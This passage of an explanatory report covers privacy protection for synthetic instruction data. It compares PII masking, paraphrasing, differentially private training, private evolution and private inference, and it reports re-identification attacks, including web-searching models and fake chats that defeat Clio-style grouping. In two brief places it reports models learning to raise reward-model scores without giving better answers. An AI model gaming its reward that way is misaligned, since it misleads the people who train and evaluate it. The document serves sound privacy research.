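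A system can only replace the PII it detects. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) makes this point about its own system, which uses Privacy Filter to find the PII. On 100 short examples built from seven templates, the filter's recall was 62.7%, so more than a third of the PII would have stayed in the text.

### Asking a model not to copy

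In *DP-OPT*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2023) provided an early warning about relying on instructions. They gave a small open model, Vicuna-7B, private film reviews and had it write a prompt for sorting reviews into positive and negative. The model copied some of the reviews into the prompt, changing only the capitalisation.

The researchers then told the model to give no examples, but it still leaked private reviews, and a membership inference attack reached an AUC of 0.73. When they told it to invent examples instead, none resembled a private review, but the AUC was still 0.69. A person checking the resulting prompt for copied reviews would have approved it, even though its wording depended on which reviews the model had received.

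The experiment used an old model and a single task. Without either instruction, the attack averaged 0.77 on the film reviews and one other dataset and did no better than guessing on two more, so the leak depends heavily on the data. But the audit of six rewritten datasets found the same pattern with a newer model.

### Finding people in paraphrased text

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) measured what an attacker who already knows three facts from a person's record could find in cleaned text. The attacker's facts are worded differently from the record. A search model looks for the cleaned record that best matches each fact, and the attacker picks the record with the most matches.

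They tried this on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows how often the attacker picked the right record and how well the cleaned data kept the original mix of topics, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Cleaning method | Right record found | Topic mix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0.92 |
| Masking with Microsoft's Azure PII tool | 82% | 0.96 |
| Removing sensitive details, then paraphrasing | 74% | 0.57 |
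| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 65% | 0.92 |

The last method uses GPT-4o to guess eight attributes of the writer, such as age, occupation and location, then rewrites the text to make them harder to guess, and does both steps three times. It protected people best and kept the topic mix intact, but the attacker still found about two records in three. Illness isn't one of the eight attributes, so the method could hide Holt's job but leave her dialysis in the text.

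On medical exam questions, Xin and colleagues estimate that the Azure tool left 74% of the information in each patient's record available to the attacker. Masking made little difference, since the estimate for untouched text is 85%. The test is partly unfair because the tool is designed to find names and numbers, while the records consist mostly of symptoms and test results. The attacker is also unusually well informed, because all three facts come from the record. A colleague of Holt's would know at least as much about her, though a stranger wouldn't.

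These results also show that passing a near-copy filter does not make a paraphrase private. On a scale where 1 means nothing in common, the paraphrased conversations scored 0.74 for difference in wording but only 0.38 for difference in meaning, so a filter that compares words would let most of them through. Such a filter is still worth running, because paraphrasing models sometimes copy long passages, which are easy to find and delete.

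A filter that compares meaning would catch the paraphrase of Holt's prompt, but it would also reject most other good paraphrases, because they are supposed to mean the same as their seeds. The firm could loosen the filter until enough instructions passed, but many of those would stay close to one customer's story.

### Counting customers per topic

Anthropic's Clio system summarises what people do with Claude. It groups similar conversations and discards any group below a minimum number of accounts or conversations (*Clio*, 2024). A model then checks the summaries of the remaining groups and removes any that contain private information.

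A firm could use the same idea to choose topics for synthetic instructions, which would remove any subject that only one customer raised. The protection depends on what the generator receives next. If it gets a short description of the topic, such as "hiding the reason for an absence", Holt's details are probably gone. But if it gets the prompts in that group, they still include Holt's dialysis, however many people share the topic.

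The count also protects a person only if the other people in the group are real. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker can add fake chats that get grouped with one person's chat, so that the group passes the minimum and its summary describes that person. They attacked a local copy of Clio using invented medical chats. An attacker who knew someone's age, gender and one symptom extracted their medical history in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong. Neither PII removal nor the model checking the summaries reliably stopped this.

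The attack worked on fewer people when there were many more real chats. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to the system. In August 2026, it reported that outside testers could not re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers didn't consider an attacker who adds chats. If a firm counted paying business customers instead of accounts, the attack would be much more expensive because the attacker would need several fake companies.

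### Attackers who search the web

Language models can now search the web for the person behind an anonymous text. Anthropic has published 1,250 anonymised interviews with people about their use of AI. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, found 53 in which a model with web search could identify the speaker or narrow the search to a few people, such as the authors of a paper. They cleaned these 53 interviews in several ways and had three models try again:

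| Cleaning method | Speakers identified, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10–12 |
| AURA, their own method | 0–7 |

AURA first uses a model with web search to list details that could identify the particular speaker, in addition to the usual eight attributes. It rewrites the interview until a simulated attacker can no longer infer them, or until it reaches a set number of rounds. It then generates several replacements for the changed passages and picks the version that reveals least, breaking ties in favour of the one that loses the least useful content. The cleaned interviews kept 72–76% of the content the researchers considered useful for analysis.

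This is the best result for rewriting so far, and its list of details could well include Holt's island and her night shifts. But a score of zero only means those three models failed. The interviews had also been anonymised before, and about 4% of them were still identifiable.

In October, Wen and Li (2026) ran a harder test in *AgentDoxx*. They had a model write 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. The researchers knew who each interview was about, so they could check every guess. After they removed names and other direct identifiers, the five best set-ups still identified the right person 47–48% of the time.

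The researchers then masked all remaining named entities, such as places and organisations, in a sample of interviews in which models had already identified the person. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing the identifying details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

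Of the guesses that the six strongest set-ups marked as high-confidence, 89–97% were correct. Being able to identify which guesses are likely to be right makes an attack more serious under the European regulators' guidelines.

Most support customers are harder to identify than the people interviewed, who each spoke about 800 words and had a public web page. A 30-word prompt contains much less to search for. The risk is greater for customers whose work is public, such as researchers.

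### The case for using these steps anyway

Masking removes the strings a stranger could use to do the most harm. Anyone can misuse a password or a card number, whereas the mention of dialysis harms Holt only if the reader knows who she is. If a firm could afford only one protection, removing credentials and account numbers would probably prevent more damage than any other measure at the same cost.

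Privacy Filter runs on a laptop, so the unmasked prompts never have to leave the firm's machines. OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work. Masking and paraphrasing barely reduced accuracy in Xin and colleagues' test. A model answered 69% of the medical questions correctly with the original patient records and 67% after either method, compared with 44% when it had no record.

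Removing identifiers does less to protect company secrets. In OpenAI's example, Privacy Filter masks the names, contact details, file number and launch date in a business email, but not the company's plan to launch a product. OpenAI warns against treating the filter as an anonymisation tool.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) objects more generally that nobody can write a complete specification of what to remove, because whether a passage is private depends on context that the text may not contain. Cleaning therefore reduces the risk by an unknown amount. An audit can estimate that amount only for known attacks, and the web-search results show how quickly new ones can appear.

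## Training a generator with differential privacy

Masking and paraphrasing work only if a person or a program recognises the sensitive parts of a prompt. Differentially private training instead limits how much any single prompt can change the generator, whatever the prompt contains, so Maren Holt's dialysis gets the same protection as her staff number. The training adds noise, which can make the synthetic instructions worse.

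### How DP-SGD works

Language models normally learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For each example in a batch, the training program computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error on the example. The program averages the gradients and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. An unusual prompt can have a very large gradient, because the model predicts it badly, and can move the weights a long way towards reproducing its wording.

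DP-SGD, the private version that most later work builds on, comes from Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch B, including each of the N examples independently with probability q.
2. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
3. It clips the gradients. If a gradient is longer than a threshold C, the program shrinks it to length C and keeps its direction.
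4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the result by the expected batch size L = qN and uses this noisy average to move the weights.

The noisy average is therefore

$$\tilde g=\frac1L\left(\sum_{i\in B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right).$$

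Because of the clipping, adding or removing Holt's prompt changes the sum by at most C. In one of the generators that Yu and colleagues trained, C was 0.5, σ was 0.81 and a batch had about 4,096 prompts. Holt's prompt could move the sum by at most 0.5 in any direction, and the noise in that direction had a standard deviation of about 0.4. But if 40 prompts in the batch move the sum in the same direction, say because they all ask how to swap a shift, together they can move it by up to 20, far more than the noise. The generator can therefore learn what customers commonly ask for while learning little about any one of them.

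### Adding up the privacy loss

Noise of 0.4 doesn't hide a change of 0.5 very well. Holt has further protection because an attacker doesn't know which batches included her prompt, and with these settings each batch had only a 2.3% chance of including it. But training takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and each one reveals a little more. The firm needs a way to add up these privacy losses, which researchers call an accountant.

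Abadi and colleagues showed how much depends on the accountant. In their example, each batch contains 1% of the data, σ is 4, δ is 10⁻⁵ and training runs for 10,000 steps. The best earlier method gave an ε of 9.34, and theirs gave 1.26. The training is identical in both cases, and only the proof is better. Over the range that their theorem covers, the noise needed for a given ε is proportional to

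$$\sigma\;\propto\;\frac{q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where T is the number of steps. Four times as many steps therefore require about twice as much noise.

Yu and colleagues used a newer privacy accountant. They trained for ten passes over their 180,000 prompts, or about 440 steps, with δ set at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Raising the noise multiplier by 37%, from 0.81 to 1.11, reduced ε from 5.94 to 2.86.

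The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the generator's weights and knows exactly how the firm trained it. Unlike an audit, it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

DP-SGD needs a lot of computing resources, mainly because the program has to compute and clip a gradient for every example. It also needs large batches so that the shared signal outweighs the noise. Yu and colleagues used batches of 4,096 and ten passes over the data with privacy, compared with batches of 64 and three passes without it. They used LoRA, so they trained only 13.1 million weights for a model of 13 billion. This reduces the resources needed, and earlier studies had found that it also improves quality under DP.

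### From real chats to a million synthetic prompts

The real prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and various chatbots from April to August 2023. Yu and colleagues kept only the user's first message from each English conversation. They removed conversations that a moderation tool had flagged or in which the publishers had redacted a name, then removed repeated text. About 200,000 prompts remained, and 180,000 of these became the training set.

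The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on these prompts with a variant of DP-SGD, then sampled a million synthetic prompts from the tuned model. LLaMA's pretraining data couldn't have included the conversations, because Meta collected it before they began.

Clipping gradients at a low threshold led the generators to write prompts that were too short. Long prompts tend to have larger gradients, because the loss adds up over all the words, so a low threshold shrinks their gradients the most. A high threshold avoids this but requires more noise, and 0.5 worked best of the four values tested. A support firm can expect the same problem, since customers with complicated cases write the longest messages.

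### Correcting the mix with a noisy count

The million prompts did not have the same mix of subjects as the real ones. Some were barely text at all. Yu and colleagues corrected the mix in a second stage:

1. They converted each synthetic prompt into an embedding and sorted the prompts into 1,000 clusters with similar meanings.
2. Each real prompt voted for the cluster whose centre was closest to it.
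3. They added noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each cluster's count.
4. They drew synthetic prompts at random from each cluster, in proportion to its noisy count.

The counts need noise because the votes come from the real prompts. With 180,000 votes and 1,000 clusters, the average cluster gets 180 votes, so noise of 10 changes its share by about 6%. If a cluster of Python questions gets 900 votes and the noise adds 8, a final set of 180,000 prompts would contain 908 from that cluster. The same amount of noise could remove or triple a cluster with only four votes.

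Holt's prompt adds one vote to one cluster, and noise of 10 hides a single vote well. A standard formula gives an ε of about 0.54 for publishing these counts on their own. When a firm combines two noisy releases, the total ε is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared ε values. For the more private version, √(2.86² + 0.54²) is 2.91, which is the total that Yu and colleagues report. For the other version, the total rose from 5.94 to 5.98. The second stage adds little to ε because it uses the real prompts only once, while training uses them hundreds of times.

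The most popular cluster contained Python questions. The least popular contained scraps of Thai and Chinese and a stray "##", so the votes also filtered out rubbish. More clusters would describe the mix in more detail but leave fewer votes in each. The similarity scores rose as the number of clusters grew, then levelled off or fell.

Resampling requires a lot of synthetic text, because the popular clusters must contain enough prompts to draw from. Selecting 180,000 prompts took about 574,000 samples at the higher ε and 743,000 at the lower one. Generating extra samples takes more computing time but causes no additional privacy loss.

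### How similar the synthetic prompts were

Yu and colleagues compared the synthetic and real prompts using MAUVE, a score for how closely two collections of text match as a whole, with a maximum of 1. They calculated it once from single-word frequencies and once from embeddings.

| Prompts compared with the real ones | Words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN, a public instruction dataset | 0.191 | 0.124 |
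| Synthetic, ε = 2.86, before resampling | 0.932 | 0.893 |
| Synthetic, ε = 2.91, after resampling | 0.958 | 0.967 |
| Synthetic, ε = 5.94, before resampling | 0.942 | 0.912 |
| Synthetic, ε = 5.98, after resampling | 0.961 | 0.975 |
| Synthetic, no privacy, after resampling | 0.989 | 0.999 |

Resampling at the stricter setting improved both scores more than doubling ε did. The improvement in the score for meaning is partly to be expected, though, because the resampling and the score both cluster text using the same kind of embedding. The score for words is a more independent check, and it improved less.

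A high MAUVE score is also weak evidence that the synthetic data covers rare requests. If the data contained no questions about hiding a medical absence from a manager, the score would barely change.

### Results in supervised fine-tuning

To test whether the prompts were useful, Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each one and trained LLaMA models on the pairs. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with a reference model's and chose the better answer. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter models won in two tests. The first used 800 real prompts from the same collection, and the reference model was trained on FLAN. The second used AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 prompts, and the reference was an older OpenAI model. Each training set had 180,000 prompts unless the table gives another number.

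| Training prompts | Real prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Real, no privacy | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Synthetic, ε = 5.98, 300,000 prompts | 68.1% | 71.2% |
| Synthetic, ε = 5.98 | 67.8% | 71.6% |
| Synthetic, ε = 2.91 | 65.6% | – |
| Synthetic, ε = 5.94, no resampling | 62.7% | 70.2% |
| Real, trained directly with DP, ε = 5.94 | 60.7% | 64.9% |
| FLAN, no privacy | 50% | 63.9% |

On test prompts like the users' own, the model trained on private synthetic data did almost as well as the one trained on real data, with a win rate of 67.8% against 68.9%. The gap could be chance, because a win rate measured on 800 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. When GPT-4 compared the two models directly, the one trained on synthetic prompts won 48% of the time.

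The FLAN result shows why a firm would want to use customer prompts. FLAN consists of questions adapted from standard language-processing tests, and a model trained on it lost about two-thirds of its comparisons with the models trained on private synthetic prompts.

Resampling at ε = 2.91 also beat no resampling at ε = 5.94, by nearly three points. A firm that skips the second stage therefore loses both quality and privacy. The benefit was much smaller on AlpacaEval, at 1.4 points, and real prompts still led by 2.6. The smaller benefit makes sense because resampling fits the data to one group of users, which AlpacaEval doesn't represent.

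The 13-billion-parameter models followed the same pattern, winning 71.5% of comparisons without resampling and 74.0% with it. Vicuna, an open model of the same size trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, won 72.8%. There is no result for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the real prompts, so these figures can't show how much privacy protection lowered the larger model's win rate.

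### Why synthetic prompts beat direct private training

The model trained on synthetic prompts did better than the one trained on real prompts at almost the same ε. Yu and colleagues suggest that the answers explain the difference. An answer to a real prompt can repeat what the customer wrote, so direct training has to protect both the prompt and the answer. Answers are usually much longer than prompts, and the noise makes them harder to learn. With synthetic data, the noise affects only the generator. GPT-3.5 then answers each synthetic prompt, and the post-processing rule allows the customised model to learn from the pairs by ordinary training.

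This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. Training on synthetic data scored 7.1 points higher than direct training, and 5.1 of those points came from resampling, which direct training doesn't have. Model size may partly explain the remaining two points, since the generator that wrote the synthetic prompts had 13 billion parameters and the directly trained model had 7 billion. Yu and colleagues compared generators of both sizes and found that larger models cope better with DP noise.

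In other experiments, models trained directly with DP on the real text usually perform better than models trained on private synthetic text. *DP-SelFT* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that the synthetic approach can sometimes come close. Much of the earlier research on private synthetic text used simple tasks such as classification, where the answer is a single label and is very easy to protect. The advantage of synthetic prompts may therefore be specific to alignment training, where the answers are long.

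A firm would also lose much of the advantage if it wanted to keep its own agents' replies, because those are private data too. It would have to train on them with DP or have someone write new ones. Even so, annotators read the real prompts in direct training, a drawback that win rates don't measure.

### Results in reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues also used the prompts for reinforcement learning. They started with a version of phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, that others had already tuned to follow instructions. They trained it on 300,000 prompts using a ready-made reward model. During training, they measured the average reward on 800 real test prompts and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers with those of the starting model.

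The curves for private synthetic prompts closely followed those for real prompts, and FLAN did worse. With both real and private synthetic prompts, the reward kept rising late in training while the win rate fell. This is a known problem in which the model learns to get higher scores from the reward model without giving better answers.

The experiment covers only part of what a firm would do. Yu and colleagues say that, because of the cost, they used a ready-made reward model, which had been trained on public ratings. They therefore did not test whether annotators' ratings of answers to synthetic prompts would produce an equally good reward model. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) extends the approach from prompts to the preference data itself.

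All of these results come from models released in 2023 or earlier, and a language model judged their answers. Yu and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4's judgements were about as good as people's, but such judgements can't show whether an answer suits a particular firm's customers. The prompts came from people trying out chatbots, and the cleaning had removed prompts that contained blacked-out names. A support firm's logs would be more repetitive and much more personal.

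### Planted secrets and the limits of the guarantee

To check for leakage, Yu and colleagues added six invented prompts to the training data, each containing a made-up phone number or address as a secret. Two of the prompts appeared once, two appeared ten times and two appeared 100 times. They then searched 100,000 synthetic prompts for the secrets, and also gave each generator the text that came before a secret to see whether it would produce the secret.

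The generator trained without privacy wrote out one of the two secrets that appeared ten times in its training data, and both of those that appeared 100 times. When prompted, it completed all four. The private generators revealed none of the six secrets. The researchers also ranked each secret among 10,000 alternatives by how well the model predicted it, and reported the better rank of each pair. For the two secrets that appeared once, the better rank was 50th without privacy and 3,566th at ε = 5.94. The better of two random ranks would average about 3,300, so the private generator showed no sign of having learned them.

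For the secrets that appeared 100 times, the better of the two ranks at ε = 5.94 was 698th. This could be luck, because the better of two random ranks would be at least as good about 13% of the time. But the guarantee weakens with every copy because each prompt counts as one record, so a customer who mentions the same fact in many prompts has less protection than ε suggests.

The reported ε does not cover every use of the real prompts. When several prompts shared a run of ten words, the cleaning kept only the first, so deleting one prompt from the raw logs could bring another back into the training set. Strictly speaking, the guarantee therefore applies to the cleaned prompts, not the raw logs. The researchers also chose the training settings by comparing scores on the private data, and they describe the resulting privacy loss as modest. When they repeated the search using FLAN, they found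 the same settings except for the clipping threshold. A firm could avoid this loss by tuning on public prompts.

DP fine-tuning also doesn't protect anything the base model learned earlier. A firm can avoid this problem for new customers' data by choosing a base model that predates the logs. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) takes a similar precaution by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model whose pretraining data is public. Google went further with *VaultGemma* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model pretrained with DP at an ε of 2. Its developers detected no memorisation but acknowledge that it is less capable than models trained without DP. A model this small is probably a poor starting point for a firm that wants good synthetic prompts.

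### What has changed since 2024

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2026), a practical guide mostly by Google researchers, still recommends DP fine-tuning as the way to get the best synthetic text, provided the firm has enough data and computing power. Three of the guide's authors, including Yu, also worked on the 2024 study.

The method needs at least tens of thousands of records, and the guide advises against it for fewer than 5,000. If a firm with 5,000 prompts kept the batch size of 4,096, any given prompt would appear in about 82% of batches, so choosing batches at random would add very little privacy. In the second stage, 1,000 clusters would get an average of five votes each, compared with noise of 10. A large support company can easily supply enough records, but a single mid-sized business that wants a customised model often can't.

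Newer methods control the mix of prompts before generation instead of correcting it afterwards. In the simplest version, the firm puts a label, such as the topic, in front of each training prompt, then asks the trained generator for as many prompts on each topic as the firm needs. Tan and colleagues (2025), whose work the guide describes, took the topics from a model trained on public text and counted them with DP. Their generator had only 140 million parameters, yet its text was as good as or slightly better than that of a DP-tuned model with 1.5 billion.

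*ACTG-ARL* (2025) describes each text with several attributes, which form a row in a table. One DP method learns which combinations occur and produces an artificial table with similar ones. A generator fine-tuned with DP then writes a text to match each row. For a rota company, a row might specify a question about absences, from a hospital worker, in a worried tone. Generators trained with noise don't always follow such specifications, so the method adds reinforcement learning that rewards them for doing so. It improved MAUVE scores by 20% over earlier work. These scores can't be compared with those of Yu and colleagues because the datasets differ.

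The guide also favours protecting all of a user's records together, whereas Yu and colleagues protected one prompt at a time. For a total ε of 10, it suggests allocating 9 to training and 1 to resampling, a much larger share for resampling than in the 2024 study. This would help a firm with fewer prompts, because noise distorts smaller counts more. The guide recommends removing PII before training, even with DP, in case the software has a bug or several customers' prompts contain the same secret.

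After sampling, the firm can also delete the generator or lock it away, which leaves an attacker with less to work with.

### Mistakes that break the guarantee

A firm that trains with DP-SGD can still report the wrong ε, most commonly because of how it forms batches. The usual calculations assume that the program chooses each example independently at every step, but most training software shuffles the data once and works through it in order, because this is faster. Abadi and colleagues described this shortcut in 2016, and many academic papers still use it while calculating ε as if examples were chosen independently. Ponomareva and colleagues report that the true ε can be up to four times as high. A firm that made this mistake and reported 5.98 might in the worst case have a true value of about 24. It could correct this by sampling the batches independently or adding more noise.

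Packing causes a different problem. To save computing time, developers often join several short prompts into one long training example, and DP-SGD then clips the gradient of the whole example. Removing Holt's prompt therefore changes one clipped gradient into another, which can shift the sum by up to 2C, instead of the C from removing a clipped gradient entirely. If the program splits a prompt to fill the space, that prompt also ends up in two examples. The guide recommends turning packing off, but firms would be tempted to leave it on because customer prompts are mostly short.

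Some model designs also need changes before DP fine-tuning. A mixture-of-experts model sends each word to a few of its sub-networks, called experts. Some versions limit how many words each expert can take from a batch, so one customer's prompt can fill an expert and change how the model processes someone else's. Clipping each gradient separately then no longer limits that customer's influence. A training penalty for using experts unevenly across the batch causes the same problem. The guide advises developers to use a version without the limit and to drop the penalty during DP fine-tuning.

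None of these mistakes makes the synthetic text look different, and the planted-secret test above would probably miss most of them. A firm that buys a DP generator should therefore ask the supplier for ε, and also how it sampled the batches, whether it packed the prompts and what it counted as one record.

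## Private generation without training on customer text

Many of the best language models are available only through an API, and in 2024 no provider's fine-tuning service offered DP-SGD, as Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024) noted in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*. Open models can be trained directly, but some firms have too few prompts, lack the hardware, or have promised customers not to train on their text. The five methods below produce synthetic text without such training, though two of them still show the model real prompts or close rewrites of them.

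### Private evolution

In private evolution, the model never receives a real prompt. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced the method for images, and Xie and colleagues adapted it to text:

1. The firm asks the model for a large pool of candidate texts, using only public information, such as the kind of product the customers use. Random subtopics in the instructions add variety.
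2. On its own machines, the firm computes embeddings of the candidates and the real prompts. Each real prompt votes for the candidate closest to it in meaning.
3. The firm adds random noise to each candidate's vote count.
4. It keeps the candidates with the highest noisy counts and asks the model for variations on them. The model either paraphrases a winner or fills in blanks where the firm has deleted some of its words.
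5. The winners and their variations form the next pool, and the firm repeats the vote, often about ten times.

The privacy guarantee comes entirely from the noise added in the third step. The later steps use only the noisy counts and the candidates, as *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) points out for a version that produces tables, so the post-processing rule covers them. The model provider sees general instructions and the candidates that win the noisy vote. The firm must run the embedding model itself, because an outside embedding service would receive every prompt in full.

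### One round of voting

Suppose Maren Holt's rota company has 60 real prompts and four candidates, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 4:

| Candidate | Votes | Noise | Noisy count |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I swap a shift with a colleague? | 31 | −3 | 28 |
| Can I hide the reason for an absence from my manager? | 17 | +5 | 22 |
| How do I export the rota to a spreadsheet? | 11 | −2 | 9 |
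| Can the app remind me to water my plants? | 1 | +4 | 5 |

The company keeps the top two and asks the model for variations. One might be "How do I keep a medical appointment private on a shared rota?", which would probably get Holt's vote in the next round.

Holt's prompt voted for the second candidate. Without it, that candidate would have had 16 votes, and the same noise would have given 21 instead of 22. Nobody who sees only the noisy count can tell whether Holt's vote was included. The model could still invent a night pharmacist on dialysis by chance, but Holt's single vote would do little to keep that candidate in the pool.

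With δ at 10⁻⁵, this much noise gives an ε of about 0.9 for one round and 3.3 for ten. To keep ε at 0.9 over ten rounds, the company would need noise of about 12.6, and the question about plants would then beat the one about spreadsheets in about 29% of draws. With 6,000 prompts in the same proportions, the gap between the two questions would be 1,000 votes and the noise wouldn't matter.

Spreading the votes over too many candidates causes the same problem. In some of their tests, Xie and colleagues used seven times as many candidates as final texts. Producing 2,000 texts this way takes 14,000 candidates, so a dataset of 8,396 real records would give each candidate 0.6 votes on average. A firm with few prompts should therefore evolve a small set of texts. It can then have the model rewrite the final texts as often as it likes without weakening the privacy guarantee, although the rewrites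 add no information about its customers.

### How much the votes add

Xie and colleagues tested the method on business reviews from Yelp, reviews of machine-learning papers from OpenReview, and medical abstracts from PubMed. They trained small models on the synthetic text and measured the models' accuracy on real text. The table compares GPT-3.5 before any voting, GPT-3.5 with private evolution, and a much weaker generator, GPT-2-Large, fine-tuned with DP.

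| Task | GPT-3.5, no private data | GPT-3.5, private evolution, ε = 1 | GPT-2-Large, DP fine-tuning, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, star rating | 62.3% | 66.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenReview, research area | 34.4% | 41.9% | 38.6% |
| OpenReview, recommendation | 42.0% | 43.1% | 32.1% |
| PubMed, next word | 31.9% | 32.4% | 31.1% |

Private evolution beat DP fine-tuning on three of the four tasks, but on two of those, GPT-3.5 beat fine-tuning even without votes from real records. When both methods used GPT-2-Large at ε = 1, fine-tuning did better on all four tasks, though by only 0.1 points on one. The best argument for private evolution is therefore that it works with stronger models. A firm should first check how well its chosen model does without customer data. If the votes add only half a point, as they did on PubMed, the firm may not need its customers' prompts.

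Voting can only select from what the model writes, so if customers use product names or procedures that the model has never encountered, no candidate will contain them. Removing the noise doesn't help much. On PubMed, GPT-3.5 scored 32.7% without noise, only 0.3 points more than at ε = 1.

Private evolution needs far less computing than DP fine-tuning. Producing 100,000 Yelp reviews with GPT-2-Large took 27 to 139 GPU-hours with private evolution, depending on how many variations the model wrote, and 1,771 GPU-hours with DP fine-tuning and sampling.

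Ponomareva and colleagues prefer private evolution for image datasets with fewer than 5,000 records, and for an ε below 1. They also point out that the firm can count each record's vote as the record arrives, then delete the record. In *PrE-Text* (2024), users' devices compute the votes and add the noise before sending the counts, so the firm doesn't have to collect the prompts.

### Private inference

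Private inference does show the model real prompts, but it mixes the model's predictions for many of them so that none has much influence on the output. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, use this procedure:

1. The program sorts the real prompts into separate batches of, say, 250. Which batch a prompt joins depends only on that prompt.
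2. For each prompt in a batch, the program asks the model to write something similar. The model gives every possible next token a score, which produces 250 sets of scores.
3. The program limits each set of scores to the range from −c to c, then averages the sets.
4. It converts the averages into probabilities and draws one token at random.
5. It adds that token to all 250 unfinished texts and repeats the process for the next one.

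If Holt's is the only prompt in its batch about dialysis, it can raise the average score for that word only slightly. The guarantee comes from the random draw in the fourth step, which needs no extra noise. Each token drawn this way costs some privacy, however. If the program draws r tokens from a batch of s prompts at temperature τ, then

$$\rho=\frac r2\left(\frac{c}{s\tau}\right)^2,\qquad \varepsilon=\rho+\sqrt{4\rho\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

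Amin, Bie and colleagues got good text with a batch size of s = 250, c = 10, τ = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶. At these settings, generating 100 tokens from each batch, enough for three short support requests, gives an ε of about 1.1. The batches don't share any prompts, so ε stays the same however many batches there are. A firm with 5,000 prompts would have 20 batches and get about 60 requests, and a firm with 180,000 would get a little over 2,000. Yu and colleagues could draw a million from a generator trained with DP on 180,000 prompts. Doubling the batch size doubles the total output at the same ε, because there are half as many batches but each can produce four times as many tokens. Each token then takes twice as many predictions.

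A shortcut lets the program generate predictable tokens without using up its privacy budget. The program also asks the model for a prediction without any private text, and uses it if a noisy comparison shows that it is close enough to the predictions made with private text. The comparison uses up privacy budget only when the program ends up drawing a private token. On structured records about films, the shortcut raised the output at ε = 1 from 94 records to 893, and the share in a valid format from 74% to 93%. These records contain a lot of fixed punctuation and field names, so support requests would probably benefit less.

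*SynBench* (2025) reports much worse results from its own version of this method. On PsyTAR, a set of patients' drug reviews, the text was incoherent until the temperature was lowered from 1.5 to 0.5, which makes each private token use nine times as much ρ. About 90% of the tokens still had to come from the private predictions, and the privacy budget ran out before the synthetic dataset was large enough. Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, use less of the privacy budget by putting similar texts in the same batch and taking medians instead of averages. But the strength of their privacy guarantee depends on the data, so a firm learns its ε only after generation.

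Small amounts of output can still be useful. Amin, Bie and colleagues put 64 synthetic news items, generated at ε = 1, into the context of a GPT-3 model and used it to sort real news into four subjects. It sorted 78.7% correctly, compared with 84.7% using 64 real items and 24.8% using none. They acknowledge that private fine-tuning still gives better results for training a model, where more examples help.

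The privacy guarantee covers only the finished text, so whoever runs the model still sees every real prompt in full. The method needs the model's scores for all possible tokens, which commercial APIs generally don't provide. In practice, a firm has to run an open model on its own machines, which also keeps the prompts away from a provider. The firm doesn't have to train anything and can have its first examples within minutes.

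### Training a generator on noisy scores

*DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator on its own texts instead of customer text. The generator writes a batch of texts, and the firm compares each one with every private document by embedding similarity. For each text, the firm caps the similarity scores, sums them, adds noise and divides by the number of private documents. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to write texts that score highly. Whoever trains the generator sees only its texts and their noisy scores, and the noise provides the privacy guarantee. After training, the firm can generate as many samples as it wants under the same guarantee.

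To keep the generator from exploiting the similarity score, Xu and colleagues have GPT-4o rate how well each text follows its instructions, and give no reward to texts that rate poorly. In a test without noise, removing this check made the output more similar to the real PubMed abstracts but lowered the accuracy of a GPT-2 model trained on it from 38.3% to 36.9%.

The most relevant test for a support firm used 10,000 conversations from WildChat. Xu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with three billion parameters to generate synthetic conversations, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 2,000 of them, and measured how often GPT-2 correctly predicted the next token in real conversations. At ε = 1, GPT-2 scored 45.0%, compared with 43.5% when the synthetic conversations came from private evolution and 33.0% when they came from Qwen without this training. GPT-2 trained with DP directly on 2,000 real conversations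 scored 47.1%.

The results on BBC news articles were much weaker. The untrained generator scored 33.5%. DP-RFT scored 33.9% at ε = 1 but 32.8% at ε = 2 and ε = 4, even though those settings add less noise. Private evolution scored below the untrained generator at every setting.

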